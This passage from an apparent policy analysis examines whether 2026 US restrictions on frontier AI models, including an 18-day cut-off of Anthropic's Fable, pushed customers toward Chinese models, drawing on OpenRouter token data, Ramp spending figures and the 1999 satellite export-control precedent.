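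Others worry that American restrictions help China commercially. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers, the risk-intelligence company RANE warned that such moves could slow American innovation and give Chinese rivals an advantage in developing and selling competing models. Forkast, a news site, claimed in July that businesses were already "routing around" the restrictions. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the August framework's treatment of open models could help Chinese companies.

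Most of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many companies' models through one account. Gülen (2026), in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*, reported the position in February. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), from the same outlet, give figures for the autumn:

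| Period | Position of Chinese models on OpenRouter | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Week to 24 November 2025 | One of the nine most-used models | Yicai Global |
| February 2026 | 61 per cent of tokens, apparently counting only the most-used models | Gülen |
| Week to 3 May | Ahead of American models, as in every week until at least 22 November | Yicai Global |
| 7–13 September | 61.2 trillion tokens, against 21.8 trillion for American models | Yicai Global |
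| 16–22 November | 111.2 trillion tokens, against 19.2 trillion, among the top nine models | Yicai Global |

Chinese models took the lead almost six weeks before the order of 12 June, and they already had a majority among the most-used models in February. The order cannot have caused either, but it could have sped up a change that was already under way, and the Chinese lead did grow afterwards. Forkast put the Chinese share of all tokens on the platform at 46 per cent in July, and the November figure works out at about 53 per cent. If the two figures are comparable, the share rose only slowly after the cut-off.

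OpenRouter is also a poor guide to the whole market. It does not count people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, companies that buy models from Amazon or Microsoft, or anyone running a downloaded model on their own machines. Its customers have chosen a service designed to make switching between models easy, so they probably switch more often than most users.

Token counts also give a misleading picture of sales. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) shows that open-weight models from all countries rose from 31 per cent of tokens at the start of December 2025 to 78 per cent in late November 2026. Chinese developers account for 83 per cent of open-weight use, according to the news site 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026). Yet closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of customers' spending, so American companies seem to have kept most of the money even though Chinese models handle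 most of the traffic. The token and spending shares imply that customers paid roughly ten times as much per token for closed models.

### Price or the cut-off

Price explains much of the shift. From January to late November, the average price of a million tokens on OpenRouter fell from 88 cents to 14 cents. OpenRouter attributes 28 per cent of that fall to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* describes developers giving easier tasks to cheap models to save money.

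The most popular Chinese models are also unlikely replacements for Fable. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) lists the leaders for one week in October. The top three were all "Flash" models, the cheap, fast versions that developers use for large volumes of routine work. A company that had paid for Fable, Anthropic's most expensive public model, would more likely have switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed online, or to OpenAI.

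Few customers seem to have depended on Fable. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, published figures from the payments company Ramp, based on the bills of 70,000 businesses. In July, Fable 5 accounted for 8 per cent of their spending on Anthropic's models and Opus 4.8 for 28 per cent. Willison attributes Fable's low share to its cost. Some businesses may also have avoided it for fear of another shutdown, and the July figures don't show how much each reason contributed.

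American companies also moved to Chinese models. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) reports an estimate that Chinese models handled about 60 per cent of these companies' OpenRouter tokens in July, up from less than 10 per cent a year earlier. The June shutdown affected them too, but they had less reason than foreign companies to fear the next order, which might exempt Americans. Price and quality explain such a large change better than fear of further restrictions does.

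There is little evidence that the cut-off itself caused lasting changes of supplier. Companies hurried to other models when Fable went offline, some to Chinese ones, but it is unclear how many stayed with their new models after 1 July. The Pentagon is the clearest example of a customer that decided to use several suppliers, but it did so because it distrusted Anthropic, not the US government.

The governments that reacted to the June order mostly called for European or domestic AI, not Chinese AI. Europe has also become warier of Chinese technology in recent years. Reiners thinks Chinese open-weight models may still be irresistible there, because they cost much less to run and perform about as well. If so, Washington's restrictions could help China even though no European government wants that, because a ministry that can't afford its own frontier model may settle for downloading a Chinese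 one.

The US government acted on a similar fear in 2025, when it relaxed limits on sales of Nvidia chips to China, reasoning that the limits would only give the market to Nvidia's Chinese rival Huawei. But it announced new limits on chip sales in November 2026, so it does not seem to have settled on an answer.

### American satellites after 1999

Critics of export controls often point to communications satellites. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed, and engineers from American satellite companies advised the Chinese investigation. Members of Congress feared this advice would help China build better missiles. Congress moved commercial satellites onto the list of controlled munitions, and from March 1999 their makers needed State Department licences to export them.

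*The Economist* reported in 2008 that American companies' share of commercial satellite manufacturing had fallen to 50 per cent, from an average of 83 per cent before 1999. The French company Alcatel, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, developed a satellite without the controlled American parts, and a Chinese rocket launched one for a Chinese operator in 2007. That sale is good evidence that American suppliers lost some business because of the rules.

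The rules may not explain the whole decline. The telecommunications crash of the early 2000s reduced orders, and European manufacturers had merged into larger companies that could bid for more of them. Operators have also typically ordered only around twenty large communications satellites a year, so three or four contracts can move a country's share by 15 to 20 percentage points. Some of the lost orders would probably have gone to Europe anyway. In 2014 the government moved most commercial satellites back to the less strict Commerce Department rules but kept the ban on exports to China.

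Satellite buyers could buy from American allies instead. Buyers of frontier AI have fewer such choices, so more of the business that American companies lose might go to China. But satellites take years to build and can operate for fifteen, so the effects of losing an order last a long time. Many software companies can switch AI models within days and switch back just as quickly. An eighteen-day cut-off should therefore do much less damage than fifteen years of strict licensing, unless customers expect another cut-off.

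### Whether a security gain is worth lost sales

Supporters of restrictions can accept that American companies will lose some sales, just as governments routinely forbid profitable weapons exports. The sales lost in June were probably small enough that even a modest security gain could justify them. Fable brought in 8 per cent of Anthropic's revenue from Ramp's customers in July. If it would have brought in the same share of Anthropic's total revenue while it was offline, the 18 days without it cost the company about 0.4 per cent of a year's revenue, and less if customers spent some of the money on Opus 4.8.

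If restrictions become regular, American AI companies could suffer a lasting loss of the revenue they use to pay for chips and research, which could shrink the lead that the restrictions are supposed to protect. Developers who build products around a Chinese model may also keep it after the American one returns. Refusing to sell China a model like Mythos also gives Chinese companies more reason to build one, though they would probably have tried anyway. In China, state media and the founder of the cybersecurity company 360 have responded to Mythos with worry, and the founder wants China to develop its own version.

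Researchers could measure the commercial effect of the cut-off by comparing companies that used Fable in the second week of June with similar companies that used only Opus 4.8. Chinese models became cheaper for both groups, but only the first group lost access to Fable. If by September the Fable users had moved 12 per cent of their spending to Chinese models and the others 10 per cent, the cut-off would account for about 2 percentage points, and price and quality for most of the rest. The comparison should use spending, since token counts exaggerate the importance of cheap models, and it should separate foreign customers from American ones. OpenRouter and Ramp probably have much of the data needed.

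The distillation dispute could also be tested if American providers found a way to block most large-scale copying. Washington's view would look right if Chinese models then fell further behind. If the gap of several months stayed about the same, restricting access to American models would do little to preserve the lead.
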